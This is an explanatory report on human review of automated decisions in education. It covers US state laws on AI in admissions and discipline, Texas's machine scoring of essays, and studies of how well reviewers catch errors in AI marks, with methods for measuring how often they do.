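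Institutions subject to the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on student records, have an easier way to comply. They can use their existing procedures for correcting records and hearing complaints, if these offer a reasonable way to ask for reconsideration. This avoids duplication but may weaken the right, because FERPA lets families challenge inaccurate records but generally not the judgment behind a decision. For example, a university could have a procedure for correcting a misspelt name but nobody to reread an application.

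Students cannot sue under the act. Only the Colorado attorney general can enforce it, and must usually allow 60 days to correct a fixable violation. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation. But the legislature budgeted for only 0.4 of an extra full-time post in 2026–27, so the office is unlikely to investigate many individual rejections.

Enforcement of the Colorado act may also start late. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the AI company xAI has challenged the act in federal court and has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an order blocking the act. The attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

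### Are Colorado's public schools bound?

The Colorado act probably does not cover school districts, though its text leaves some doubt. It applies to any "person doing business in Colorado" that uses covered software, which is an odd description of a school district. However, the education provisions mention a "district complaint or appeal process", which suggests that legislators had public schools in mind, and the act also covers decisions about essential government services.

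In a letter accompanying its October draft, the Department of Law said that the act does not apply to state and local governments, though it encouraged them to comply voluntarily when they provide essential services, Mondaq reports. School districts are local government bodies, and public universities belong to the state. Although the letter is not a court ruling, a public school is unlikely to face a case under the act, because only the attorney general, who heads the department, can enforce it.

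The act covers private schools and private universities, including nonprofit ones. Companies that sell covered software must also give their customers documentation about its limits and instructions for human review. They owe these documents to organisations that the act covers, so a public district may have no right to them and would be wise to ask for them in its contract.

### California's test of human involvement

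California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They are part of the state's consumer privacy law, which applies to for-profit businesses that meet certain thresholds. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) puts the main threshold at about $28 million in annual revenue, though a company can also qualify through the amount of personal data it handles or sells. The rules therefore don't bind public schools or nonprofit universities, but they could bind a large for-profit college.

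The rules cover significant decisions, which include admissions, degrees and other credentials, and suspension or expulsion. But they apply only if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that the business uses the output to decide "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the test for human involvement, under which the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
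- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

In California, a for-profit college whose admissions officers meet this test is exempt from the rules on automated decisions, even if the officers give a lot of weight to a predicted-success score. In Colorado, the same college would probably still owe rejected applicants a review. California's approach is closer to the British one, and applicants would find it just as hard to check.

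When the rules apply, the business must either let people opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. In admissions, it has to do neither if it uses the technology solely to assess how well an applicant would perform, and if the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A college that admits students by predicted grades alone could therefore avoid both duties, although this is one of the cases where applicants would most want human review.

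### Washington's failed bill and other state laws

Colorado and California have given public school pupils little protection, so a Washington State bill written for public schools attracted interest. Its sponsor, Senator T'wina Nobles, argued that technology should not replace human judgment or undermine students' rights. In Washington Senate Democrats' *Nobles bill to protect students from harmful uses of AI* (2026), Derick Harris, leader of the advocacy group Black Education Strategy Roundtable, adds that AI can worsen existing disparities in discipline by flagging vulnerable students "without context".

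The Washington House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis SSB 5956* (2026) describes a bill that would have barred schools from using an automated system as the "sole or determinative basis" for any discipline decision. Schools could not have suspended, expelled or removed a student, or referred one to the police, based solely on a prediction or score. They also could not have taken these steps based solely on data from surveillance technology "without independent human investigation and consideration of context".

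The bill would also have restricted scores that estimate a student's likelihood of violence or misconduct, but the wording was weak. It would have prohibited using an automated system as the sole or determinative basis *to generate* such a score, so a company could have argued that its score was allowed because it also relied on teachers' reports.

The bill did not become law. It passed the Senate and reached the House on 10 February 2026, but went back to the Senate Rules Committee on 12 March, and BillTrack50's *WA SB5956* (2026) lists it as dead from that date. An older Washington rule prohibits schools from suspending or expelling a student solely because of a threat assessment, which a team of staff carries out when a student's behaviour seems threatening. But according to the text of Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5956* (2026), existing state laws do not expressly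 address AI in school discipline.

Some other states have passed narrower laws, such as Texas's House Bill 8 on rescoring borderline essays. A 2025 Nevada law bars public schools from using AI to do the mental-health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. Ohio requires only that districts adopt policies on AI, which need not give students a review. Districts can also set stricter rules for themselves, and New York City has its own.

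### One suspension under different wordings

Suppose a public high school uses software that reads messages on students' school accounts. Daniel, who is 15, is messaging a friend about a video-game tournament and writes, "I'm going to kill them all on Friday." The software gives the message a threat score of 91 out of 100 and recommends a five-day suspension. The assistant principal sees the score and notices that Daniel had a detention last month. She approves the suspension without opening the conversation.

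Most of the laws above would not bind this school, but if a state or district based a discipline rule on one of them, the result would depend on which law's wording it copied.

| Wording | Is her approval enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The score may not be the sole basis (as in IDEA) | Probably | The detention is a second factor |
| The score may not be the sole or determinative basis (Washington's bill) | Probably not | She would not have suspended Daniel without the score |
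| A person must make the final decision (a common policy wording) | Yes | She made it |
| A person must analyse the output and other relevant information (California) | No | She did not read the conversation |
| A person must review the decision on request (Colorado) | Yes, at first | Daniel's parents can ask for a review afterwards |
| A person must investigate independently (Washington's bill) | No | Nobody looked into what Daniel meant |

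*Goss v. Lopez* would bind the school whichever wording it chose. The assistant principal has to tell Daniel about the accusation and listen to his response. A two-minute conversation might be enough to resolve the matter, but if Daniel is frightened or has a reputation for lying, she might listen to him and still trust the score.

The "final decision" wording makes it clear who is responsible, but does not require that person to know anything about the case. A ban on using the score as the sole basis for a decision is only slightly stronger, since most students have something in their records that a school could cite as a second reason. Extending the ban to using the score as a "determinative" basis helps, but a parent would then have to prove what the decision-maker would have done without the score.

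If a review is requested, someone with the authority to clear Daniel's name could read his case carefully. However, a five-day suspension may end before the review does, and some parents will not know they can ask for one. Review on request suits a rejected university application better, because the applicant may still be able to take up the place later.

An independent investigation fits Daniel's case best, because the school got a fact wrong that anyone could have checked. It would take staff longer, but they would need to do it only when considering a suspension, not for every alert. An investigation would help less with an essay score, where there is little to investigate and a second scorer who has not seen the first score would be more useful. A district writing its own discipline rule could require an investigation before any suspension and let families ask for a review by someone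 who was not involved in it.

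## Choosing who reviews, when, and with what information

A law may require a person to review an automated decision, but it leaves most of the review's design to the school or exam body. LOTI advises public bodies that a review should be timely, meaningful and competent. All three aims take time from the same staff. If reviewers check more cases, they can give each one less attention, and if they read every case carefully, they may finish too late to help the student.

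### Which decisions get a person, and when

An organisation that can't review everything can pick cases by what is at stake, by how doubtful the output looks, or at random. Texas uses all three methods for its state test essays.

Choosing cases by their stakes sends human reviewers to the decisions where a mistake would change a student's prospects. A one-point error matters a lot to a student who is one point short of the next performance level, but hardly at all to a student in the middle of a level. Texas began automatic rescoring on this basis in December 2025. For the first round, the Texas Education Agency (2026) planned to give districts a report of original and updated essay scores, so they could see how often a second reading changed a score. However, a student who just reached a level because the engine scored the essay too high does not get a second reading.

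Picking by doubt misses mistakes that come with a high confidence value, and a random sample includes only a few of them.

The right time for a review depends on how easily the harm can be undone. A suspension may end before a later review does, but a second reading of a test score can wait a few weeks, provided nobody acts on the score in the meantime.

### Who reviews

The checklist in the ICO's *Human review* calls for reviewers who are suitably qualified and trained, independent, and able to influence senior managers. Independence is easy to overlook in a school. A deputy head who chose the monitoring software or first accused the student has a reason to find that the software's alert was right.

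The expertise a reviewer needs depends on the decision. In Texas, essay scorers study sample essays, practise on others and must pass a qualification test before they score, according to the Texas Education Agency. Knowing the student helps someone reviewing a dropout prediction or a suspension, but can bias an exam marker.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) builds on a framework in which an effective overseer has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. Legal tests of meaningful involvement mainly concern power and knowledge, but a reviewer can have both and still be exhausted or bored.

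Good reviewers may also become scarce. Many examiners in England are practising teachers, and Williamson warns that if software replaced most of them, fewer teachers would gain experience of marking. Fewer people could then judge the software's marks or take over if it failed.

### What the reviewer sees first

A reviewer who sees that the software gave an essay 7 out of 10 is likely to ask whether 7 is defensible. For many essays 6, 7 and 8 are all defensible, so the reviewer will usually agree with the software. This pull towards a number the reviewer has already seen is called anchoring. Williamson lists anchoring and uncritical checking among the risks of having people review AI marks, and notes that a person who marks in parallel with the software avoids anchoring.

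Reviewers of automated marking should normally decide on their own mark before they see the machine's. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that people can assess a system properly only if their judgment is at least partly independent of it.

Hiding the output has drawbacks. The reviewer needs about as long as a first marker would, and cannot concentrate on the system's known weaknesses. The reviewers whom Faas, Kerstan and colleagues studied wanted more insight into how the AI reached its decisions. As a compromise, the reviewer can record a provisional mark, then see the software's mark and give a reason for any change. The exam board should keep both of the reviewer's marks.

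Alerts need a different approach, because a reviewer cannot investigate one without knowing what triggered it. But a school can still show the reviewer the message and the surrounding conversation before the risk score.

Data Protection Report (2019) summarises the British regulator's advice that reviewers should have information the system did not consider, because otherwise they tend to rely on its output. In its recruitment example, software counts an applicant's years of experience, and a person assesses skills that an application form cannot capture. Similarly, a college adviser with a dropout prediction could ask the student why she missed three weeks of classes. An examiner with an anonymous essay can only read it afresh, so it is more important to hide the software's mark.

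Some systems also produce written reasons for a mark. Williamson cites Naismith and colleagues, who caution that the reasons GPT-4 gives may not reflect how it reached a rating, and may rationalise a biased rating. Reviewers can use these reasons to find passages worth rereading, but should check the reasons against the essay.

### Time and motivation

Two small studies looked at how people experience reviewing AI output. In the earlier one, Faas and colleagues held four workshops, each with three people who had a background in psychology or computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI model's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for points the AI had awarded unjustly, making sure borderline cases were fair, or concentrating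 on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark.

The organisation should choose the cases for reviewers, because they understandably prefer answers they enjoy, and choosing cases that way is a poor way to find errors. The workshops are better evidence of what frustrates reviewers than of which approach catches the most wrong marks. They had only twelve participants, and the time limit probably caused some of the frustration.

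The second study was longer and took place in a real course. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant discussed exercises with 159 students, and the tutors had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The researchers observed twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors found the workload mostly tolerable and had enough freedom in how they did the work. But they disliked the repetition, had little contact with the students or each other through the task, and could not see whether their comments changed anything. The course team used the comments to update the assistant only once.

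The researchers then made six changes to the interface. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, which made the task more stimulating, and a sharing feature gave them a sense of community. The tutors were still unsure of their impact. With only eight tutors at one university, the study can't show how large these effects would be elsewhere, and reading chat logs differs from marking exams. Still, a better interface seems unlikely to make up for never hearing what happened after an intervention. An exam board could tell its reviewers each week which of their changes stood and what faults they had uncovered.

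The ICO recommends a manageable caseload but doesn't specify how many minutes each case should take. An organisation could time a few experienced people on a sample of real cases and use the results to plan its staffing.

### When the reviewer disagrees

The organisation has to decide in advance whose mark counts when the software and the human reviewer disagree. Williamson considers it essential to make clear who is accountable for the final mark, and which of the two makes the decision and which checks it. In Texas, the human score stands. Other systems average the two marks, or call in another examiner if the gap is large. Averaging is hard to justify when one mark is plainly wrong, since it leaves the student with half the error.

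If reviewers can accept a score with one click but have to write a paragraph to change it, many will accept it to save effort. The ICO recommends logging overrides and the reasons for them. Asking reviewers for a short reason when they agree as well would make the effort more equal, though it would take more time. The ICO also recommends having a way to re-review cases if one reviewer's decisions are unsound, and a manual process to use if reviewers find a fault that casts doubt on the whole system.

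### Four designs for marking

An exam board can combine these choices in four main ways. Williamson describes the benefits and drawbacks of each, but only a design with a person as the main marker complies with Ofqual's current rules.

In the most cautious design, an examiner marks every script and software marks it separately as a check. Another examiner looks at the script if the two marks differ by more than a set amount. This avoids anchoring and helps the board monitor its markers, but it saves no marking time, and the other examiner has to be confident enough to weigh a human mark against a machine's. The design can catch a careless examiner, but not a mistake that the examiner and the software share. For example, software trained on human marks may have learned the markers' dislike of unconventional arguments.

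A board could instead let the software mark first and have a person second-mark every script. Williamson sees no efficiency gain here either, though the results would be very useful for research on automated marking. In principle the reviewer can correct any error, but they are likely to miss a wrong mark that looks plausible. If the board hides the software's mark to prevent this, it has more or less recreated independent marking at the same price.

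Referral and sampling save time because people read only some of the scripts. But a person may then assess one student's essay and software another's, in effect by slightly different criteria, and the board has to show that this is fair. If a reviewer finds a wrong mark in a sample and somebody can explain it, the board could re-mark only the affected scripts. Otherwise, it may have to consider re-marking every script, a question that Williamson leaves open.

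With statistical monitoring only, specialists watch figures such as the average mark and the differences between groups of students, but nobody reads scripts to correct individual marks. The specialists may notice that an engine has become harsher or treats one group differently, but some errors barely show in the figures. If the engine gives 500 students two marks too many and another 500 two marks too few, the average does not change. Williamson asks how far such monitoring counts as human review, and cites Schneider and colleagues, who want a person to verify automated scores even though this would significantly reduce the efficiency gain.

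### The cost of checking 20,000 essays

The designs differ greatly in how much reviewer time they require. The comparison below assumes that an exam board has 20,000 essays and that a careful reading takes four minutes.

| Design | Human reading time | Errors it can reach | Errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent human marking, software as a check | 1,333 hours, plus further readings where marks differ | Those that make the two marks differ | Those the examiner and the software share |
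| Human second marking of every script | 1,333 hours | Any, in principle | Wrong marks that look plausible |
| Human marking of a referred 25% | 333 hours | Those in referred essays | Wrong marks with high confidence values |
| Human marking of a 2% random sample | 27 hours | A few of each common kind | Most individual errors and rare problems |
| Statistical monitoring only | None, but specialists' time | Shifts in the average, differences between groups | Individual errors |

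Ten examiners working 35 hours a week would need almost four weeks to second-mark every essay, or about one week to second-mark only the referred essays. If the board required a person to check every essay but paid for only 333 hours, each essay would get one minute.

Suppose the software gets 1,000 of the essays, or 5%, seriously wrong. If the referral rule picks out half of these, reviewers have a chance to correct 500, and the other 500 students keep the wrong mark. A 2% random sample would contain about 20 of the wrong marks. This does not help the other 980 students, but if the reviewers recognise the errors, the board can estimate the error rate at roughly 3% to 7%. Rare problems are harder to find. If the software misjudges 40 essays because they have an unusual form, there is a 45% chance that the sample will include none of them.

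A sensible compromise is to refer the doubtful essays to reviewers and also have them check a random sample of the rest. In this example, checking 2% of the 15,000 essays that the rule did not refer takes another 20 hours and shows roughly how many errors the rule misses.

### How Texas divides its essays

Texas combines referral and sampling on a much larger scale. The Texas Education Agency reports that in spring 2024, people scored 28.2% of the 9.7 million essays and short answers in the reading tests, and the scoring engine alone scored the rest. For essays, the human share ranged from under 24% in English II, the second high-school course, to more than 37% in fifth grade.

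The state refers an essay to a person for low confidence if its confidence value is in the lowest tenth. It referred 16.5% of essays for this reason because Cambium rebuilds the engine's models with new human scores soon after the test. The state refers an essay if either the old or the new version gives it a low confidence value.

Rebuilding the models depends on people scoring essays quickly. When Cambium rebuilt them in 2024, it had human scores for only 17% of the randomly selected essays, and for only 6% in English II. The two human scorers had agreed on most of these essays, so the new models probably learned less from essays on which scorers disagreed.

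The referral rule does find difficult essays. In fifth grade, the engine's score for ideas (out of six) differed from the human score by more than a point on about 12% of randomly selected essays and 23% of low-confidence ones. Low-confidence essays made up about a fifth of those the rule could have referred, so the rule caught roughly four in ten of these large disagreements. The same calculation for the other grades, and for the language conventions score, gives between a quarter and a half. Most of the other essays with large disagreements kept the engine's score. Not all of these disagreements were engine errors, since human scorers also disagree with each other.

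The engine flagged about 5,600 essays for unfamiliar vocabulary. Expert scorers reviewed them and, in every grade, gave at least 97% of them zero for ideas. The agency's report suggests that the state might stop referring such essays to experts. This would save the experts' time, but if the state had done so in 2024, about 50 third-graders who received some credit might have received none.

Before using the engine for a question, the agency requires it to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. The agency also told The Austin Chronicle that if the engine doesn't match human scorers closely enough during scoring, the state pauses it, reprograms it and rescores the affected responses. The agency put its savings from 2023 to 2024 at about $9.8 million, with almost 10,000 fewer scorers, but the figures it gave The Texas Tribune imply a drop of just over 4,000 scorers.

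### Zero scores and the dispute with districts

After Texas introduced the engine in December 2023, zero scores became a source of conflict. According to the teachers' union Texas AFT, roughly eight in ten written responses in the autumn English II exam received zero, compared with about a quarter in the spring, when people scored all of them. The Texas Education Agency replied that many students who take the exam in autumn have failed it before. It also said in a presentation that a redesign of the test had changed the essays and the scoring criteria. The redesign could explain a difference from earlier years, but not the difference between spring and autumn, because both exams used the new design.

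Comparing the engine's scores with human scores for the same essays is fairer. In the random sample from spring 2024, the engine's average for English II was slightly higher than the human average for both ideas and language, so the engine was probably not harsher in general on that exam. But this comparison does not show what happened the previous December, when the questions and models were different, and it leaves out the essays that fixed rules automatically gave a zero.

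Those automatic zeros are a gap in the state's design. Texas takes its random sample from the remaining essays, so the sample cannot show how often the fixed rules are wrong. Reviewing 2% of the automatic zeros in 2024 would have meant reading about 6,400 essays, nearly half of which had eight words or fewer.

In 2024 a group of Texas districts sued the state's education commissioner, partly over computer scoring. They lost in July 2025, according to the Longview News-Journal. The court's opinion quoted Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on testing and testified for the state. Ho attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement. The districts had pointed out that many scores rose when people reread the essays. Chief Justice Scott Brister answered that rescoring can show whether a person and the computer disagreed, but not necessarily which was right.

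This objection is reasonable, especially since the state never lowers a score on review and districts tend to send in tests they expect to improve. If a second reading moved scores up and down at random, only the rises would count. But this does not easily explain the third-grade results. Dallas sent back about 450 third-grade tests in 2025, and 85% of them received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases the score rose by at least four points out of ten, which seems too large a change for ordinary disagreement between careful readers. Automatic zeros may account for some of these gains, since they were most common in third grade in 2024, but the published figures do not separate them from other scores.

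Some districts have responded by adding their own review. Arlington ISD, a district near Dallas, sent 3,268 written responses to human scorers in 2026, and 22% of them came back with a higher score. The district now does this routinely. Writing scores also affect its schools' ratings. CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reports that six campuses gained a letter grade after an earlier appeal over writing scores, and 38 others improved by less than a full grade.

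David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership and policy at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Austin Chronicle that the rescoring results were a concern but not decisive evidence against the engine. He was more worried that "people stop checking" and that the state would monitor the engine less carefully as the years went by.

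## Testing whether reviewers catch the system's errors

Even if an exam board gives its reviewers authority, training and time, it may not know how many wrong marks they catch. Williamson cites research by Graydon and Lehman, who warn that people may check work less well than they would do it themselves, particularly when most of it is correct and checking lets them skip the thinking that the original task required. A reviewer of software that is right 97% of the time works under both conditions.

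### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias and anchoring both draw a reviewer towards the software's answer. Automation bias applies only to answers from machines, but a reviewer can anchor on any number, including a colleague's mark, and may still believe she has made up her own mind.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study from pathology, measures the two separately. Participants first made an estimate alone and then made another with an AI prediction in view. The researchers counted automation bias when a correct first estimate became a wrong one after the AI had given wrong advice. They measured anchoring by how far people moved:

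anchoring = |second estimate − first estimate| ÷ (|second estimate − AI's estimate| + |second estimate − first estimate|)

A result of 0 means that the person kept their original figure, and 1 means that they adopted the AI's. If an examiner would have given an essay 8 but gives it 7 after seeing the software's 5, she has moved one mark out of a possible three, so her result is one third.

A reviewer who moves towards the software's answer may be acting sensibly. Collins's *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* discusses an experiment in which researchers told participants that an AI model was 85% accurate, although it was right only about two-thirds of the time on the test cases. Participants who believed the 85% figure had good reason to follow the model. An exam board that wants reviewers to rely on its software appropriately should therefore tell them how often the software is wrong,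 and on what kinds of script.

### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

The most direct evidence about teachers comes from a study in Greece, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). The researchers showed 1,339 teachers a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For about half the teachers, four answers were correct and the exercise deserved an 8. For the others, only one was correct and it deserved a 2, so the proposed mark was always three points off. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system, then asked what mark the exercise deserved.

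When the proposed mark was too low, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too high, the average distance was about 1.9 points with the colleague's label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

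The label seems to have mattered less than the wrong mark itself. Leaving the 5 unchanged would have meant an error of three points, so on average teachers removed only about half of the error when the mark was too low, and less when it was too high. They corrected this little even when they believed a colleague had made the mistake, and although they only had to count the correct answers. But no group marked the same exercise without a proposed mark, so anchoring may not explain all of the remaining error. Some teachers might have given a weak student more than 2 anyway, as encouragement.

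These averages don't measure how often teachers caught errors, because an average distance of 1.5 points could mean that half the teachers corrected the mark fully and half left it alone, or that all of them corrected it halfway.

The AI label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. An exam board that chooses its keenest users of technology as reviewers may not get the most critical reviewers. Goulas et al. think the label worked mainly because teachers believed in the AI's ability. This explanation is less well supported than the main result, because teachers were asked about ability only after they had marked, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague.

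### How many wrong scores experts notice

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) counted how often people noticed errors planted in an AI system's scores in *EduPanel*, although the scores were for teaching videos, not student work. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and rated each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, stated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors.

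The analysis covers 26 planted errors, and participants rejected the wrong score 44% of the time. They noticed 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, which turn the lowest possible score into the highest or the reverse. They noticed undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%). They also rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores.

Participants revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Because they had recorded a rating before seeing the AI's, they could reject a wrong AI score by keeping their own. An examiner who starts from the software's mark has to change it to correct an error, which is another reason to have reviewers record a provisional mark first.

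### When the software's score helps

Seeing a machine's score can also improve people's marking. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones in China marked 50 English essays alone, then could revise their marks after seeing an AI system's scores, explanations and confidence values. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the official scores and 0 is no better than chance, the trainees rose from 0.53 to 0.66. The experienced teachers rose from 0.71 to 0.77, but with only five of them, this gain could be due to chance.

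The AI system alone reached 0.73, so the trainees still did worse than the software after seeing its scores. An exam board that let the trainees overrule the software would probably have made its marks less accurate. The experienced teachers did slightly better with the software than either they or the software did alone. The researchers planted no errors, so the study shows what happens when the AI is mostly right but gives little evidence of how teachers respond when it is badly wrong. No group marked the essays twice without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

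Reviewers can also trust software too little. In an interview published by MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of how likely a statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI alone would have done.

The design of a review task affects how many errors people correct. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check AI-suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. Exam marking is different work, but the finding about corrections supports making it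 about as much effort to agree with the software as to disagree.

Warnings may help a little. In another experiment outside education, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who were not warned. But someone who noticed only one error would also have answered yes, so these figures don't show how many errors either group missed.

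### Calculating how many errors remain

Even good reviewers can correct only the errors that reach them. If the software makes N decisions and gets a share e of them wrong, the number of errors left after review is:

errors left uncorrected = N × e × (1 − q × d)

Here q is the share of errors that reach a reviewer, and d, the detection rate, is the share of those that the reviewer notices and corrects. Suppose an exam board uses software to mark 20,000 essays, and the software gets 600 of them (3%) seriously wrong.

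| Situation | e | q | d | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers see every essay and catch half the errors | 3% | 1 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Only 60% of the errors reach a reviewer | 3% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 420 |
| The same, but reviewers catch 80% of what they see | 3% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 312 |
| The same, but reviewers catch everything they see | 3% | 0.6 | 1 | 240 |
| Better software, with reviewers who catch half | 1.5% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 210 |

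If 60% of the errors reach a reviewer, even perfect reviewers would leave 240 students with a wrong mark. Halving the software's error rate would help more students than making the reviewers perfect. A board deciding how to spend money on accuracy should compare these options before training more reviewers.

The formula treats all errors as equally easy to spot, although people notice large ones more often. It also leaves out correct marks that reviewers wrongly change. If reviewers checked all 20,000 essays, objected to marks as often as the participants in the video study did, and changed every mark they objected to, they would correct about 264 of the 600 errors but also change 1,940 of the 19,400 correct marks. Trained examiners with a clear mark scheme should do better, and many of their changes would be small. But because correct marks are much more common than wrong ones, even a low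 rate of mistaken changes can outweigh the corrections. A board should therefore measure how often reviewers change correct marks as well as how often they correct wrong ones.

### Planting known errors

Staff will report some of the software's faults without any test. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 19 teachers in Washington State, in which one teacher noticed that the AI had scored some students out of 20 on an assessment worth 10 points. Almost anyone would notice that error, but a plausible 6 for an essay that deserves a 9 attracts no attention. Asking reviewers can't reveal how many errors they missed.

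The board can measure the detection rate, d, by planting errors. Senior examiners choose scripts whose marks they agree on, and the board gives these to reviewers with wrong software marks, mixed in with their normal work. The share of planted errors that reviewers correct is an estimate of d. Scripts from an earlier year are safest. If the board uses current ones, it must restore the correct marks before it issues results.

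The planted errors should resemble those the software makes, vary in size, and include marks that are too high as well as too low. They also have to be real errors. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but discarded eight, because the experts had not clearly agreed on the right score or nobody could have checked it from the video. Williamson notes that an essay may have a range of legitimate marks, so a planted mark must fall outside that range.

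Planting too many errors makes the test unrealistic. At a 3% error rate, 1,000 scripts contain about 30 real errors. Adding 100 more would give reviewers over four times as many errors as usual, and they would probably become more alert. Spreading the planted errors over several weeks is better. The board can tell reviewers that it routinely plants errors, provided it does not say when.

If reviewers correct 40 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate of the detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 50%. At those rates, about 300 to 410 of the 600 errors in the earlier example would remain if all of them reached a reviewer. If reviewers corrected 160 of 400 planted errors, the interval would narrow to about 35% to 45%. The uncertainty is greater if a few reviewers handled most of the planted scripts, because the result then depends heavily on who they were.

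The same test provides very little information about any one reviewer. A reviewer who catches four out of ten errors could have a true detection rate from 17% to 69%. A board should not rank its reviewers, let alone dismiss one, based on so few test cases.

### Marking a sample again without seeing the first marks

The board can also take a random sample of marks that reviewers have already checked and give the scripts to other examiners, who see neither the software's mark nor the reviewer's. This blind second marking finds the software's real errors, including kinds nobody thought to plant. If the board also samples scripts that no reviewer saw, it can estimate the error rate e and the share q of errors that reach a reviewer.

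The main weakness of comparing reviewers with blind examiners is that careful examiners disagree. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) compared AI marks with human ones on a computer vision exam that 570 students took. Two human graders marked every exam and differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35, while the best of 171 AI set-ups had an average error of 1.64. On an exam like this, a two-mark gap between a reviewer and a blind examiner is no evidence that the reviewer missed anything. The board can send larger gaps to a principal examiner, whose mark may be treated as definitive, though Williamson points out that it does not have the same status as an objectively correct answer.

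Blind marks also help detect anchoring. Suppose the software gives a set of scripts an average of 20 out of 35, blind examiners give them 24, and reviewers who saw the software's marks give them 21. The blind examiners may be too generous, but the reviewers have stayed close to the software's marks. For a fair comparison, the board should randomly assign examiners of similar experience to blind marking or review.

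If the software errs on 3% of essays, a sample of 400 contains only about 12 errors, too few to estimate the reviewers' detection rate reliably. The board will therefore usually need to plant errors to estimate d.

### Comparing override rates

The override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect, because a board that logs changes already has it. The board can use it to detect a weak review if it also knows the software's error rate. Suppose reviewers check all 20,000 marks and change 1% of them, or 200. If the software got 3% wrong, it made 600 errors, so the reviewers corrected at most a third of them. They corrected fewer if some of the marks they changed were right.

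Reviewers who change more marks are not necessarily reviewing well. Those who change 3% of the marks could be correcting all 600 errors or changing 600 correct marks. A low rate can mean that reviewers are careless or that the software made few errors.

Differences between reviewers are easier to interpret if the board allocates scripts at random. If one reviewer then changes two marks in 1,000 and another changes 30, the difference is too large to be luck. The first may be accepting almost everything, or the second may be replacing reasonable marks with personal preferences. Testing both reviewers on planted errors and on marks known to be correct can help to show which. The board could also check whether reviewers change fewer marks towards the end of a shift.

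The board should also compare student groups. If reviewers raise the marks of 4% of fluent English speakers but only 1% of students who are still learning English, the software may have made fewer mistakes about the second group, or reviewers may be less willing to question a low mark when the English is poor. Blind marks for a sample from each group can help distinguish between these explanations. The board should also count upward and downward changes separately, because a single rate could hide a tendency to correct generous marks but not harsh ones.

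### Can required oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green doubts that people can do the checking that oversight rules expect of them, and argues that such rules can do harm by reassuring the public. An organisation can say that a person checks every decision, and so introduce a system that nobody would otherwise have accepted. The system's faults remain, and people find it harder to object to them.

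Suppose examiners marking without software would get 300 of 20,000 essays seriously wrong, and the software gets 600 wrong. Parents would reject the software on its own, but they accept it because the exam board promises that an examiner will check every mark. If the examiners catch 44% of the errors, 336 remain. The board has kept its promise, but the promise has led parents to accept a system that gives more students a seriously wrong mark than examiners would without the software.

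Green may be too pessimistic about people. Williamson cites a review by Laux and colleagues, who concluded that the research "contains ample support for humans remaining in the AI-supported decision loop". Participants in the video study caught many errors, and the experienced teachers in the essay study did fairly well. Without review, all 600 errors would remain, so Green's argument is little reason to keep the software and drop the reviewers. But reviewers can catch many errors and still leave a system worse than the one it replaced, so this evidence doesn't answer the point about reassurance.

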